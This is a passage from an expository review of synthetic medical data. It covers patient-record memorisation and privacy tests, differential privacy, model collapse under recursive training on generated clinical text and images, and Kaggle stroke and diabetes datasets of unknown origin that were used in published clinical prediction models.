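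Failing a distance test is therefore a useful warning, but passing one rules out little beyond large-scale copying. The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues advises against reporting distance measures alone. Publishing the distances can also help an attacker reconstruct records, according to *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data* by Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues.

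A large training set may reduce the danger. Zhumagambetov and colleagues tried established membership attacks on synthetic intensive-care records from four generators and found them ineffective when the training set was large enough. The full training set had 21,057 stays, compared with the 1,000 people in Yao and colleagues' most detailed test. But the intensive-care records contained only nine routine measurements, such as heart rate, and a few personal details, so there were no rare diagnoses to leak.

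### Copies of medical images

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained diffusion models on four collections of scans and used each model to generate as many images as its training set contained. On average, the models reproduced 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient several times. The table gives results for the better of the two models for each collection, except X-rays, which had only one.

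| Scans | Training images | Training images reproduced | Synthetic images that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

Comparing pixels directly would miss a copy that the generator had rotated slightly, so Dar and colleagues trained a network to recognise an image after flipping, rotation or a change of contrast. When they applied it to real images the generator had never seen, it wrongly counted 2.2% of the brain scans and 5.9% of the X-rays as memorised. These error rates are far below the rates in the table.

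Two experts each examined 50 X-rays that the network had labelled as copies, and each agreed that 44 were copies. One expert judged only 6 of these exact, and the other judged 13 exact. The rest had small differences, such as missing blood vessels. An inexact copy may still identify a patient if it preserves distinctive anatomy.

More training data lowered the share of training images that were memorised, but not always the number. When Dar and colleagues increased the X-ray training set from 5,000 to 20,000 images without changing how many times each image was used in training, the share fell from about 54% to 18%, while the number rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Training for longer increased memorisation, and the FID did not reliably indicate it. The M3-Score of Nishankar and colleagues, by contrast, reports memorisation separately from fidelity.

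Flipping and rotating the training images reduced the share of memorised X-rays from 32.6% to 5.6%, but small structures, including what looked like a wire, disappeared from some of the remaining copies. Using another type of generator may also help. A GAN trained on the same X-rays produced reasonable images and almost no copies, although radiologists preferred the diffusion model's images.

### Differential privacy

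Under differential privacy with parameter ε, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's record was in the training data, the synthetic data can raise this to at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when ε is 1, and 99.995% when ε is 10.

A high ε therefore guarantees almost nothing, although the actual leak may be much smaller than the guarantee allows. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) tested synthetic data from a wearable device and a survey at ε = 10. A simple membership attack on eight easily identifiable records did little better than guessing, but such a small, simple test is weak evidence of safety. Researchers also disagree about which values of ε are acceptable. Pilgram and colleagues found that organisations have used values from 0.1 to more than 18, and recommend testing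 for leaks even with differential privacy, unless ε is close to zero.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. To hide one patient's presence in a count, a program adds noise whose scale depends on ε, not on the size of the group. At ε = 0.1, the standard noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 14. That is negligible for a count of 10,000 patients with diabetes, but it is larger than a count of ten patients with a rare disease. Neural generators usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding noise. This reduces the influence of unusual patients most, because they would otherwise change the model most.

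Kaabachi and colleagues report that differential privacy often reduces both utility and fairness, though newer methods based on noisy counts of a few variables at a time do better than private GANs. Montoya Perez and colleagues showed that the added noise can also create false findings. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) report that differential privacy usually causes a large loss of quality in medical images.

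### The conflict over rare patients

Dombrowski and Kainz tested what generators do with rare features by adding some to real images. In one experiment, they put a feature into a single chest X-ray, trained a diffusion model and generated 30,000 images. They counted the generated images that contained the feature and reproduced the original X-ray. The expected number of such images assumes the model reproduces every training image equally often.

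| Training X-rays | Expected copies | Actual copies |
|---|---|---|
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 14,003 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 28,007 | 1.1 | 0 |

When trained on few images, the model copied the patient's X-ray and so exposed the patient. With more images it stopped copying the X-ray, but the researchers found that the rare feature tended to vanish too. The zeros in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the zero at 7,001 images would have a probability of only about 1.4% if the model were reproducing images equally often. Smaller models also copied less, and manual inspection showed that they did so by losing rare features. Ideally, the model would generate the rare feature in an image of an invented patient.

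A detailed request can make a generator reproduce a rare patient's image. Dombrowski and Kainz trained another model on X-rays paired with their written reports, after planting artificial features in images whose reports were either very unusual or very common. Given the unusual reports as requests, the model produced 361 images with the planted features, 335 of which were copies of training images. Given the common reports, it produced no images with the features. The model did not reproduce features that appeared in only one training image with either type of report. A generator might learn a real rare disease more easily than these artificial features, because the disease also affects the rest of the body in ways that other patients share.

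How a generator handles rare patients can therefore improve its privacy score while lowering its coverage score, or the reverse. If a hospital has three patients with a rare disease, a generator protects their privacy by omitting them but gets full marks for coverage by copying all three. Kaabachi and colleagues found that some studies use similar distance measures for privacy and utility, so closeness to the real data counts against a generator on privacy and in its favor on utility. Evaluators can avoid this by counting the synthetic cases of each rare condition and how many of them are copies.

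Synthetic data can be both private and clinically useful only if the generator learns the disease separately from the people who have it, which requires data from several patients. In Dombrowski and Kainz's experiments on chest X-rays, the first signs of this separation appeared when about three training images had the planted feature. Even with nine, only one of 50,000 generated images showed it.

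## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

If a generator leaves out a rare disease, no model trained only on its output can learn that disease. When developers train one model after another on synthetic data, such gaps accumulate, causing model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects and removes the tails of the original data, which are its rare cases. In medicine, these include uncommon diseases and unusual forms of common ones.

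### Why rare cases disappear first

Even a perfect generator can lose rare diseases by chance. Suppose one of a hospital's 5,000 patients has a certain disease. If a generator learns this rate exactly and produces 5,000 synthetic patients, there is a 37% chance that none of them has the disease. If a developer trains a new generator on these patients and keeps repeating the process, the chance that the disease has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 69% after four. After four rounds, the chance is 15% for a disease that starts with five patients and practically zero for one that starts with 100. A rare disease that survives may become more common by chance, but one that disappears cannot return, because later generators have no examples to learn from.

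Real generators lose rare cases faster than this because their settings favour likely outputs. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and developers usually adjust these probabilities to avoid odd text. A "temperature" below 1 shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. Other settings exclude the least likely words.

In an invented example, 5% of real X-ray reports mention a small collapsed lung, so the odds against a mention are 19 to 1. Sampling from a model at a temperature of 0.7 raises these odds to the power of 1/0.7, which makes them 67 to 1. Only 1.5% of the synthetic reports then mention the finding. A model trained on those reports learns the 1.5% rate, and sampling from it at the same temperature cuts the rate to 0.25%. A third round cuts it to 0.02%, and a fourth to about 1 report in 200,000. Generating more reports would not raise the rate,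 since each report has the same reduced chance of mentioning the finding.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that biased estimation speeds up collapse. According to theoretical work cited in *SynthSentry* (2026), collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution instead of shrinking all of it evenly. A score that averages over all patients may therefore change little while rare diseases disappear from the synthetic data.

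### How generated text enters medical records

AI scribes are one way that model output gets into medical records. These programs listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and the hospital stores it with notes written by people. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* mentions a large practice group whose scribes generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year. According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, scribes integrated with a hospital's software can also fill in the electronic record.

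Hospitals later supply these records to research databases, and developers train new models on them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a subtle collapsed lung whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly state "no acute findings". The reports stay in the record, and a model trained on them learns to treat such X-rays as normal. According to figures cited in the paper, 31.5% of US hospitals had already introduced generative AI into clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon.

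A developer who receives the records usually cannot tell which notes a model drafted. *SynthSentry* points out that earlier studies of model collapse give no method for deciding whether an unlabelled collection contains generated text.

### Four rounds of training on synthetic records

He and colleagues simulated this loop with more than 800,000 synthetic items. They trained a model on real medical data and used it to generate a synthetic dataset. They then took a fresh copy of the original model, from before the medical training, trained it only on the synthetic dataset and used it to generate another one. They did this for four rounds. Because each round restarted from the original model, the decline must come from the data and not from training one model for too long.

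| Experiment | Real data at the start | Change over the four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports, written without an image | 216,307 reports | Distinct words: 12,078 → about 200 |
| Notes from several specialties | 790 notes | Distinct medical terms: 656 → 222 |
| Glaucoma notes | 1,000 notes | Diagnostic terms down 78.5% |
| Discharge instructions, written from each patient's diagnoses and drugs | 9,464 patients | Practical advice: 7.89 → 1.18 items per 1,000 words |
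| X-ray reports, written from real X-rays | 9,781 X-rays | Share of reports that were unique: 96.2% → 0.9% |
| Chest X-ray images | 5,534 images | FID: 22.9 → 115.9 |

Rare findings disappeared from the text. None of the X-ray reports sampled from the fourth round mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. They covered mostly pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts.

The models also became much worse at predicting real notes while becoming more certain about their own. The researchers measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. For the notes from several specialties, perplexity on real text rose from 17 to 787. A developer who checked a model only on synthetic text would miss this decline.

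The number of distinct words can be a misleading measure of variety. In the glaucoma notes, it grew from 11,195 to 37,456 because the models added irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became rare. This experiment used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The other text-only experiments used versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards.

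### Reports that miss what the X-ray shows

The model that wrote reports from X-rays received the same real images in every round, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. By the fourth round it produced fewer than 90 different reports for 9,781 X-rays. The program searched for the most probable report for each image, which probably sped up the convergence on a few standard texts.

The rate of false reassurance, which He and colleagues define as a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray shows a life-threatening condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. They do not make clear whether the percentage refers to all reports or only to those on patients with such a condition. Sensitivity for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), fluid in the lungs and enlarged hearts fell below 10%. The share of reports with hallucinations, defined as invented findings or impossible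 anatomy, stayed at about 20%, so most of the added harm came from omissions.

Several other results in the paper contradict each other:

- Sensitivity for a collapsed lung falls from 82% to 30% in one place. In another, the share of X-rays reported as showing a collapsed lung rises from 34% to 95%.
- The fourth-round model calls 95% of X-rays normal, which is incompatible with finding a collapsed lung in 95% of them.
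- The share of normal reports at the start is 60% in a figure caption and 40% in the text.
- Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs drops from 83% to almost zero, but elsewhere the rate of reporting it stays stable.
- A combined safety score falls by 55% or by 70%.

None of these figures can support a conclusion. The false-reassurance rate comes from the same reports, so it should also be treated with some caution. A rise is plausible, though, because fewer than 90 texts cannot describe the illnesses of thousands of patients.

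### Images that become more alike

For images, the researchers trained a diffusion model on chest X-rays of 128 by 128 pixels. The FID, which is lower when synthetic images are closer to real ones, was 22.9 for the first set of synthetic X-rays and 51.3, 78.8 and 115.9 for the next three. Consolidation and pneumonia became much less common, while enlarged hearts, which appeared in most of the real X-rays, stayed about as common.

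The share of images showing men rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered more closely around 60. The generator did not receive a patient's sex or age, so a program presumably estimated them from the images. Such a program may become less reliable as image quality falls, which could explain part of the shift.

The researchers also trained diagnostic models on 5,000 synthetic X-rays and compared them with models trained on 5,000 real ones. The models trained on synthetic X-rays had an AUROC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures and for fluid around the lungs. The test set had only 500 X-rays, so it probably contained few fractures or lesions. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently help, whereas Moroianu and colleagues found gains with a generator trained on 68,000 X-rays.

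### Physicians rewrite 100 discharge summaries

Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use. Each of four generations of models had written one summary for each of 25 patients, and the physicians did not know which generation had written each summary. The generations are numbered differently from those in the other experiments because here the first generation was trained on real summaries.

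| Generation | Training data | Text changed | Generated text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real summaries | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| 2 | Output of generation 1 | 65.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 and 4 | Output of the previous generation | 87.6% on average | Under 22% |

He and colleagues conclude that two rounds of training on synthetic text make such documents clinically useless. But even the summaries from the model trained on real data needed 57% of their text changed, and hospitals would probably not use a model that poor. So about two-thirds of the final editing burden existed before any synthetic training. The paper does not name the model, though its experiment on discharge instructions used a version of GPT-2. A better model might decline more slowly, or just as fast from a higher starting point.

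The increase from generation 1 to generation 2 is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the generation 1 figure runs from 46.9% to 66.7%. The jump to 87.6% is too large to be due to chance.

### Three remedies

He and colleagues then tested three ways to prevent the decline. For text, they trained GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports and repeated the four rounds under different conditions. The model trained on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4 on real text.

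| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds | Distinct words in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with quality filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | Not reported |
| 75% real | 6.2 | Not reported |

Mixing in real reports greatly reduced the damage to perplexity, and most of the benefit came from the first 25%. But it did not restore the variety of the output, and with 25% real data the model used even fewer distinct words than with none.

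For images, 25% real data did not reduce the drift in patients' ages, which was 10.5 years, compared with 10.3 years for synthetic data alone. The drift fell to 8.6 years with 50% real data and 7.6 years with 75%. With 50% real data, 52.6% of the images were of male patients, close to the original 53.2%, but this share did not move steadily closer to the original as the proportion of real data rose.

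More synthetic data did not prevent model collapse. Perplexity was higher with more synthetic reports than with the fixed number, but the scores varied so much (211.5 ± 209.0 for the fixed number) that the difference may not be reliable. Using five times as many synthetic X-rays improved the FID only from about 192 to 172, and 74% of the patients were male in both cases. This fits the invented example of the collapsed lung, where the condition appears at the same reduced rate in a larger sample.

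Quality filtering keeps the synthetic reports that most resemble real ones and the least typical real reports, which are meant to preserve rare cases. At 25% real data, filtering more than doubled the number of distinct words and improved image FID by 40%, to nearly the level reached with 50% real data. He et al. state in their abstract that mixing and filtering effectively preserve diversity, but a model with a vocabulary of 93 words could not write useful X-ray reports.

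The researchers also calculated a "confidence gap" between perplexity on real and synthetic text. For purely synthetic training, they report a 196-fold gap in one passage and a 140-fold gap in another. The perplexity on real reports is the same in both passages, so it is the safer measure.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In He and colleagues' main design, each synthetic dataset completely replaces the one before it. Hospitals instead keep their old records and add new patients' laboratory results, scans and biopsies every day. Doctors also edit drafts, and a scribe works from a real conversation.

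Theory suggests that keeping the old data makes a large difference. If an average estimated from n real patients has variance v, the formula for synthetic averages gives a variance of 2v for the same estimate from n synthetic patients. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites this doubling as a general result for fitted statistical models. If each synthetic dataset replaces the last, every round adds v, so the variance is 5v after four rounds and grows without limit.

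If the researchers instead pool all the real and synthetic data collected so far, each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and shifts the average less. After one synthetic batch the variance is v(1 + 1/4), after two it is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9), and so on. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the standard error is never more than about 28% larger than with the real data alone. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models' test error also levels off when data accumulate.

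Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Alemohammad and colleagues compared three loops for image generators: synthetic data only, synthetic data plus a fixed set of real images, and synthetic data plus new real images in every round. According to *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), they concluded that any loop without new real data ultimately collapses. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* disputes that interpretation, arguing that quality levelled off in the loop with a fixed set of real images.

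*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) takes the more pessimistic view that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Some of the disagreement is about how collapse is defined. The paper's experiments compare a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and find the mixture worse, whereas the work on accumulation tests whether errors keep growing from round to round. Both results can hold, because a model can stop getting worse and still be worse than one trained on real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that a minimum share of real data may be sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse.

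The collapsed lung example shows how this could happen in a hospital. The finding is mentioned in 5% of real reports, and each model learns the rate in its training data perfectly but generates text at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the share of reports that mention the finding in the data available after each round.

| Data kept for the next model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
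|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic reports | 1.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| The original reports and all synthetic ones | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Half new real reports, half new synthetic ones | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Keeping the original reports slows the loss but does not stop it, because the synthetic share keeps growing and the generator is biased in the same direction every time. The π²/6 limit applies only to chance errors. A steady supply of new real reports stops the decline, but the finding's rate settles at 2.8%, little more than half the true rate. A model trained on such data would underestimate how common the finding is without appearing to have collapsed.

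*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies the case closest to a hospital's, in which developers collect new real data in every round. It derives a minimum weight for the new data, above which collapse does not occur. The result is theoretical and does not include a specific number for hospitals to use. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, which concerns computer models of individual patients, recommends using synthetic data to supplement real data, limiting the ratio of synthetic to real data, and keeping some real examples out of training.

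It is unclear how much doctors' edits protect the records. Doctors catch conspicuous errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch clinic describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). A missing symptom is harder to notice in a fluent draft, and omissions are the errors that matter most for collapse. If doctors correct wrong words but accept incomplete notes, the records will still lose rare findings, though more slowly than in He and colleagues' experiment.

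### Two newer medical tests

In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) added a comparison that He and colleagues' main experiments lacked. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 to answer 5,000 questions about biomedical research, each with a passage of real text. One series of models was then trained three times on the previous model's answers, and the other three times on the original human answers. They tested both series on 1,000 expert-labelled questions.

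For the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, the results changed as follows between the first and last generation:

| Measure | Synthetic answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answer on diseases named (F1) | −0.134 | +0.010 |
| Share of named diseases and chemicals that appear in the passage | −0.241 | +0.086 |
| Average length of the answer | 42 → 60 words | 43 → 38 words |

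Repeated training by itself therefore does not explain the decline. Answers became longer but less closely tied to the passage. They did not become more repetitive, but the settings prohibited repeating any three-word sequence. Bhandari and Lingthep say that their results do not establish universal collapse. They ran each experiment only twice, and their measures depend on exact wording, so a correct synonym counts as an error. They also had the model always choose the most probable next word, which favours likely text as strongly as possible.

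The larger model declined more than the smaller one. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts this for synthetic data that differ substantially from real data, but comparing two sizes of one model gives only weak evidence for a general rule.

Rewriting existing notes seems to do less damage. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had language models rephrase real hospital notes, then rephrase the result, for five rounds. Models trained on the rephrased notes predicted hospital readmission about as well after five rounds as after one. They gradually got worse at assigning detailed diagnosis codes, sometimes by a large margin. The rephrasing models stayed the same throughout, so the study tests repeated rephrasing rather than repeated training.

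Even one round of rephrasing lost many details. Liu, Soni and Nguyen split a small sample of notes into individual facts and used another language model to check them. About 90% of the facts in notes rephrased by Llama-3.1 were supported by the original, but for notes of more than 2,000 words, only 31% of the original facts remained. Rephrasing the notes in short pieces raised this to 79% but produced slightly more unsupported claims. Mistral, another language model, kept 72% of the facts in long notes.

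The rephrased notes improved the recognition of rare diagnoses when they were added to the real notes instead of replacing them. For 391 codes that each appeared only ten times, the F1 score on real notes rose from 0.036 to 0.104, which is still very low.

### The warning about "clinical model autophagy"

Shih (2026), a physician and independent researcher, argues in the viewpoint article *Clinical Model Autophagy* that the same process could damage the medical record itself. The article has no data of its own. Shih uses "autophagy", which means self-consumption, for a decline in diagnostic quality when hospitals repeatedly train models on unverified AI-generated records. Shih expects "interpretative drift", in which the model replaces rare or serious disease with average, benign findings although patients are as ill as before.

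In Shih's thought experiment, a model reads a cancer scan and correctly reports a spot with an uptake value of 12.4, a sign of intense activity. It then calls the spot normal tissue instead of a growing tumour. The accurate number and fluent text could make a busy doctor less likely to question the interpretation.

Shih acknowledges that this scenario is speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale. Shih also states that training on synthetic data inevitably leads to irreversible collapse, but the work on accumulation contradicts this. The article's main medical source is an early version of He and colleagues' paper, so it does not independently support their findings.

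Shih proposes a "Data Purity Standard" with two parts. Hospital software would attach a tamper-evident digital mark to every AI-assisted entry so that developers could exclude them from later training. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate collections of signed documents, such as pathology reports and discharge summaries, that doctors produced without generative AI. Developers would use the vaults to train and correct future models, and committees would audit the vaults for gaps in the patients they represent.

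Shih notes that a mark shows where a text came from but not whether it is correct. Excluding every AI-assisted note would also discard doctors' additions and corrections. Shih accepts that the vaults would leave less data for training, that changing old hospital systems would be expensive, and that records written by people have their own biases. The vaults could also become outdated. If most doctors come to use AI scribes, the notes written without AI will increasingly be old ones, with few patients on new treatments, or will come from doctors and clinics that have not adopted them.

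## Has data of unknown or synthetic origin already reached patient care?

Data of unknown origin have probably reached patient care already. The best-documented case involves two tables of patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes, on Kaggle, Google's website for sharing datasets and holding modelling competitions. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, found 125 published studies that had used one of these tables to build a clinical prediction model, which estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age and blood sugar. They found evidence that clinics had used three of the models. Nobody has established whether the records are real, synthetic or made up, and nobody has documented harm to a patient.

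### Why the two tables are suspect

Gibson and colleagues checked both tables' documentation against nine items on the data's origin from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Queensland University of Technology, where Gibson is a doctoral student. The documentation doesn't explain when, where, why or how the data were collected. A copy of the stroke table's description, *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, lists the source only as confidential and restricts the data to educational use.

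The tables also contain thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real records have gaps because staff measure only what they need. A patient with a broken wrist, for example, may never have a blood sugar test. Someone who makes up records tends to fill in every cell. Duplicates suggest copying, and can put the same patient in both the training and the test data.

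Neither sign proves that the records are artificial. Hospital software can export the same patient twice, and different real patients will match by chance if a table contains only a few broad characteristics. Only about 0.3% of the stroke table's cells are empty, but more information is missing because the table lists some patients' smoking status as "Unknown".

Synthetic records can pass both checks. For *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, Uddin (2025) used GPT-4o to generate 50,000 stroke records and left out some values so that users could practise handling missing data.

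Keerthana and Hussain published *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* in October 2026, four months after Gibson and colleagues' paper appeared. They report training a neural network on 1,000 public records to sort patients into five groups, most of them genetic diseases. The records had no gaps or duplicates, and each group had between 196 and 205 patients. Keerthana and Hussain state that they could not find out whether the records came from patients, from a generator fitted to patient data or from a simulation. Yet they interpret differences between the groups as "a real biological signal", an interpretation that holds only if the records came from real patients.

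The consequences for the Kaggle models depend on where the data came from. If the stroke records are real, a model may work for similar patients, though nobody knows who those patients are. If a generator made the records from real ones, the model has learned the generator's omissions and distortions too. If someone made up the numbers, the model has learned that person's ideas about who has strokes.

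We cannot distinguish these cases by testing a model on other rows of the same table. Keerthana and Hussain's network was 94% accurate on records that may not describe real people.

### How the origin got lost

Many researchers who used the stroke table gave their own account of where it came from. Retraction Watch lists papers that attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the consulting firm McKinsey, or organisations including the World Health Organization. According to *Predictive modelling and identification of key risk factors for stroke*, McKinsey created the dataset from the records of 5,110 people in Bangladesh, but the source is confidential. The paper also states that the full dataset has 29,072 records and that 30% are public, which would be about 8,700 records, not 5,110.

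Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that most of these researchers are clearly lying, because they name different sources for the same data. Some may instead have copied a claim from an earlier paper without checking it.

Even careful work can make the data look more reliable than they are. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, a statistical methods paper, uses the stroke table as an example for a sample-size calculation. It calls the table a "retrospective cohort", which means a group of real people whose past records researchers have examined. It gives the stroke rate as 4.87%, or about 250 of the 5,110 people. Even if all of them are real, every model built from this table depends on the same 250 or so strokes.

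Combining or copying tables makes the origin of the data harder to trace. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* describes a dataset made by merging Kaggle files on stroke and heart disease, removing duplicates and dealing with missing values. Such cleaning is routine, but it can erase the signs that made Gibson and colleagues suspicious. Uddin modelled the 50,000 synthetic records on the Kaggle stroke table, so their users know that GPT-4o produced them but not whether the patients in the original table existed.

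Gibson and colleagues found 86 review articles that cite the models. Barnett describes this as a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review go back to check the original data. One systematic review, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries.

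*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease, records whether each study had its own patients or reused a public dataset, because studies of the same dataset are not independent evidence.

Some researchers treat a dataset's popularity as evidence of its quality. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that used the same dataset. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026.

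### How strong is the evidence of clinical use?

The published evidence of clinical use comes largely from developers' own statements, three of which Retraction Watch describes. Developers wrote in one article that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, in another that their model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and in a third that they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These are probably the three models that Gibson and colleagues counted. The statements do not show how many patients a model assessed or whether any doctor changed a treatment because of it.

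The true number could be lower or higher than three. Researchers in this literature have given contradictory accounts of where their data came from, so they may also have exaggerated the use of their models. But a clinic can also use a published model without telling anyone. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools. Two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online, and nobody knows how many people have used them.

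Most of the papers also encouraged clinical use. The Medical Republic reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found no policy documents that cited the models, which suggests that official guidance had not adopted them.

One model was cited in a medical device patent that, according to Retraction Watch, belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. The patent does not show that anyone built the device or that a regulator authorised it.

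A bad risk estimate could cause patients to miss treatment they need or get treatment they don't. The lack of documented harm is only weakly reassuring, because such harm would be hard to recognise. If a calculator tells a woman that her risk is low and she has a stroke two years later, hospital staff see an ordinary stroke patient. The calculator's mistake becomes visible only if someone saved its result and compared it with what happened.

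### Retractions and Kaggle's reply

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the 125 studies based on the two tables (about 6%), according to QUT. Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, a blog post about research fraud, quotes a notice from June in which a journal's editors state that the "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed" for either table. The editors therefore lost confidence in the article's results, but they did not find that the data were fake.

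Kaggle has defended its decision to keep the tables online. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe where data come from. The spokesperson called the use of synthetic data on Kaggle "entirely legitimate" but said these datasets are meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research or decisions. The two tables did not break Kaggle's terms of service. The spokesperson treated the tables as synthetic but gave no evidence of how they were generated.

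Gibson and colleagues want Kaggle to remove both tables. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, told Retraction Watch that websites cannot really control how people use data but should document it better. Barnett also blames Kaggle's incentives, since the site gives badges and rankings to people who upload popular datasets.

In July 2026 Kaggle also deleted a collection of images that supposedly showed stroke patients. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that the collection included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that a stroke does not cause. Researchers had trained stroke detectors on these images. Kaggle said it removed the collection for breaching intellectual property rights, so the decision set no standard for medical accuracy.

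Missing provenance can also make real data unusable. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a Kaggle collection of children's photographs that its creator had taken from autism-related websites. The children were real, but nobody had verified their diagnoses. More than 90 papers used the photographs before journals began to investigate. Felix Ritchie, who developed a framework for safe data access, told Dominy that a register of validated datasets would be a game changer.

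### Why missing provenance hides the effects of synthetic data

An investigator can trace a patient's missed diagnosis back to synthetic data only by knowing which version of a model assessed the patient, which data trained it, which generator produced those data and which real patients' data trained the generator. In the Kaggle case, the investigator can identify the model and the table but not where the table came from. With a commercial model, even the training data may be secret.

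Missing records of where data came from can also hide an effect across many patients. In a hypothetical example, models trained on synthetic data miss 15% of sick patients and models trained on real data miss 10%. An investigator sorts the models into two groups, but the documentation is so poor that 30% of the models in each group belong in the other. The group labelled "real" then misses 11.5% of sick patients and the group labelled "synthetic" misses 13.5%. The measured difference is 2 percentage points instead of 5, so a study large enough to detect a 5-point difference could easily fail to detect it.

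Gibson and colleagues have started a follow-up study of how many prediction models use data of unknown origin. The kidney disease review is similar but covers a single condition. Its researchers recorded the type of dataset behind each model, with synthetic data as a separate category, and any evidence that the model had been deployed. Comparing dataset type with deployment could show how many models built on synthetic data have reached clinics.

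### Evidence from devices and trials

Most evidence for the benefits of synthetic training data comes from tests on stored records. Moroianu et al. and Peng et al., for example, tested their models on images that hospitals had already collected. No doctor acted on a prediction, so these tests could not show any effect on patients.

Authorised medical devices could provide more direct evidence if manufacturers disclosed which ones were trained on synthetic patient data. Researchers could then compare these devices' errors, complaints and recalls with those of similar devices. The disclosures would have to be specific, because "synthetic images" could mean anything from slightly altered copies of real scans to pictures of invented patients. The Kaggle case cannot show how common such devices are, because its only link to a device is a patent and nobody knows whether the underlying data were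 synthetic.

A silent trial tests a model on current patients without affecting their treatment. The model makes a prediction for each patient as they arrive, and the researchers store it where the doctors cannot see it, then later compare it with the patient's outcome. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* describes VALIDATE, a silent trial at hospitals in Barcelona, Heidelberg and Jerusalem. The model being tested predicts how well patients will function three months after a stroke. Enrolment began in July 2024, after ethics committees at all three sites had approved the study.

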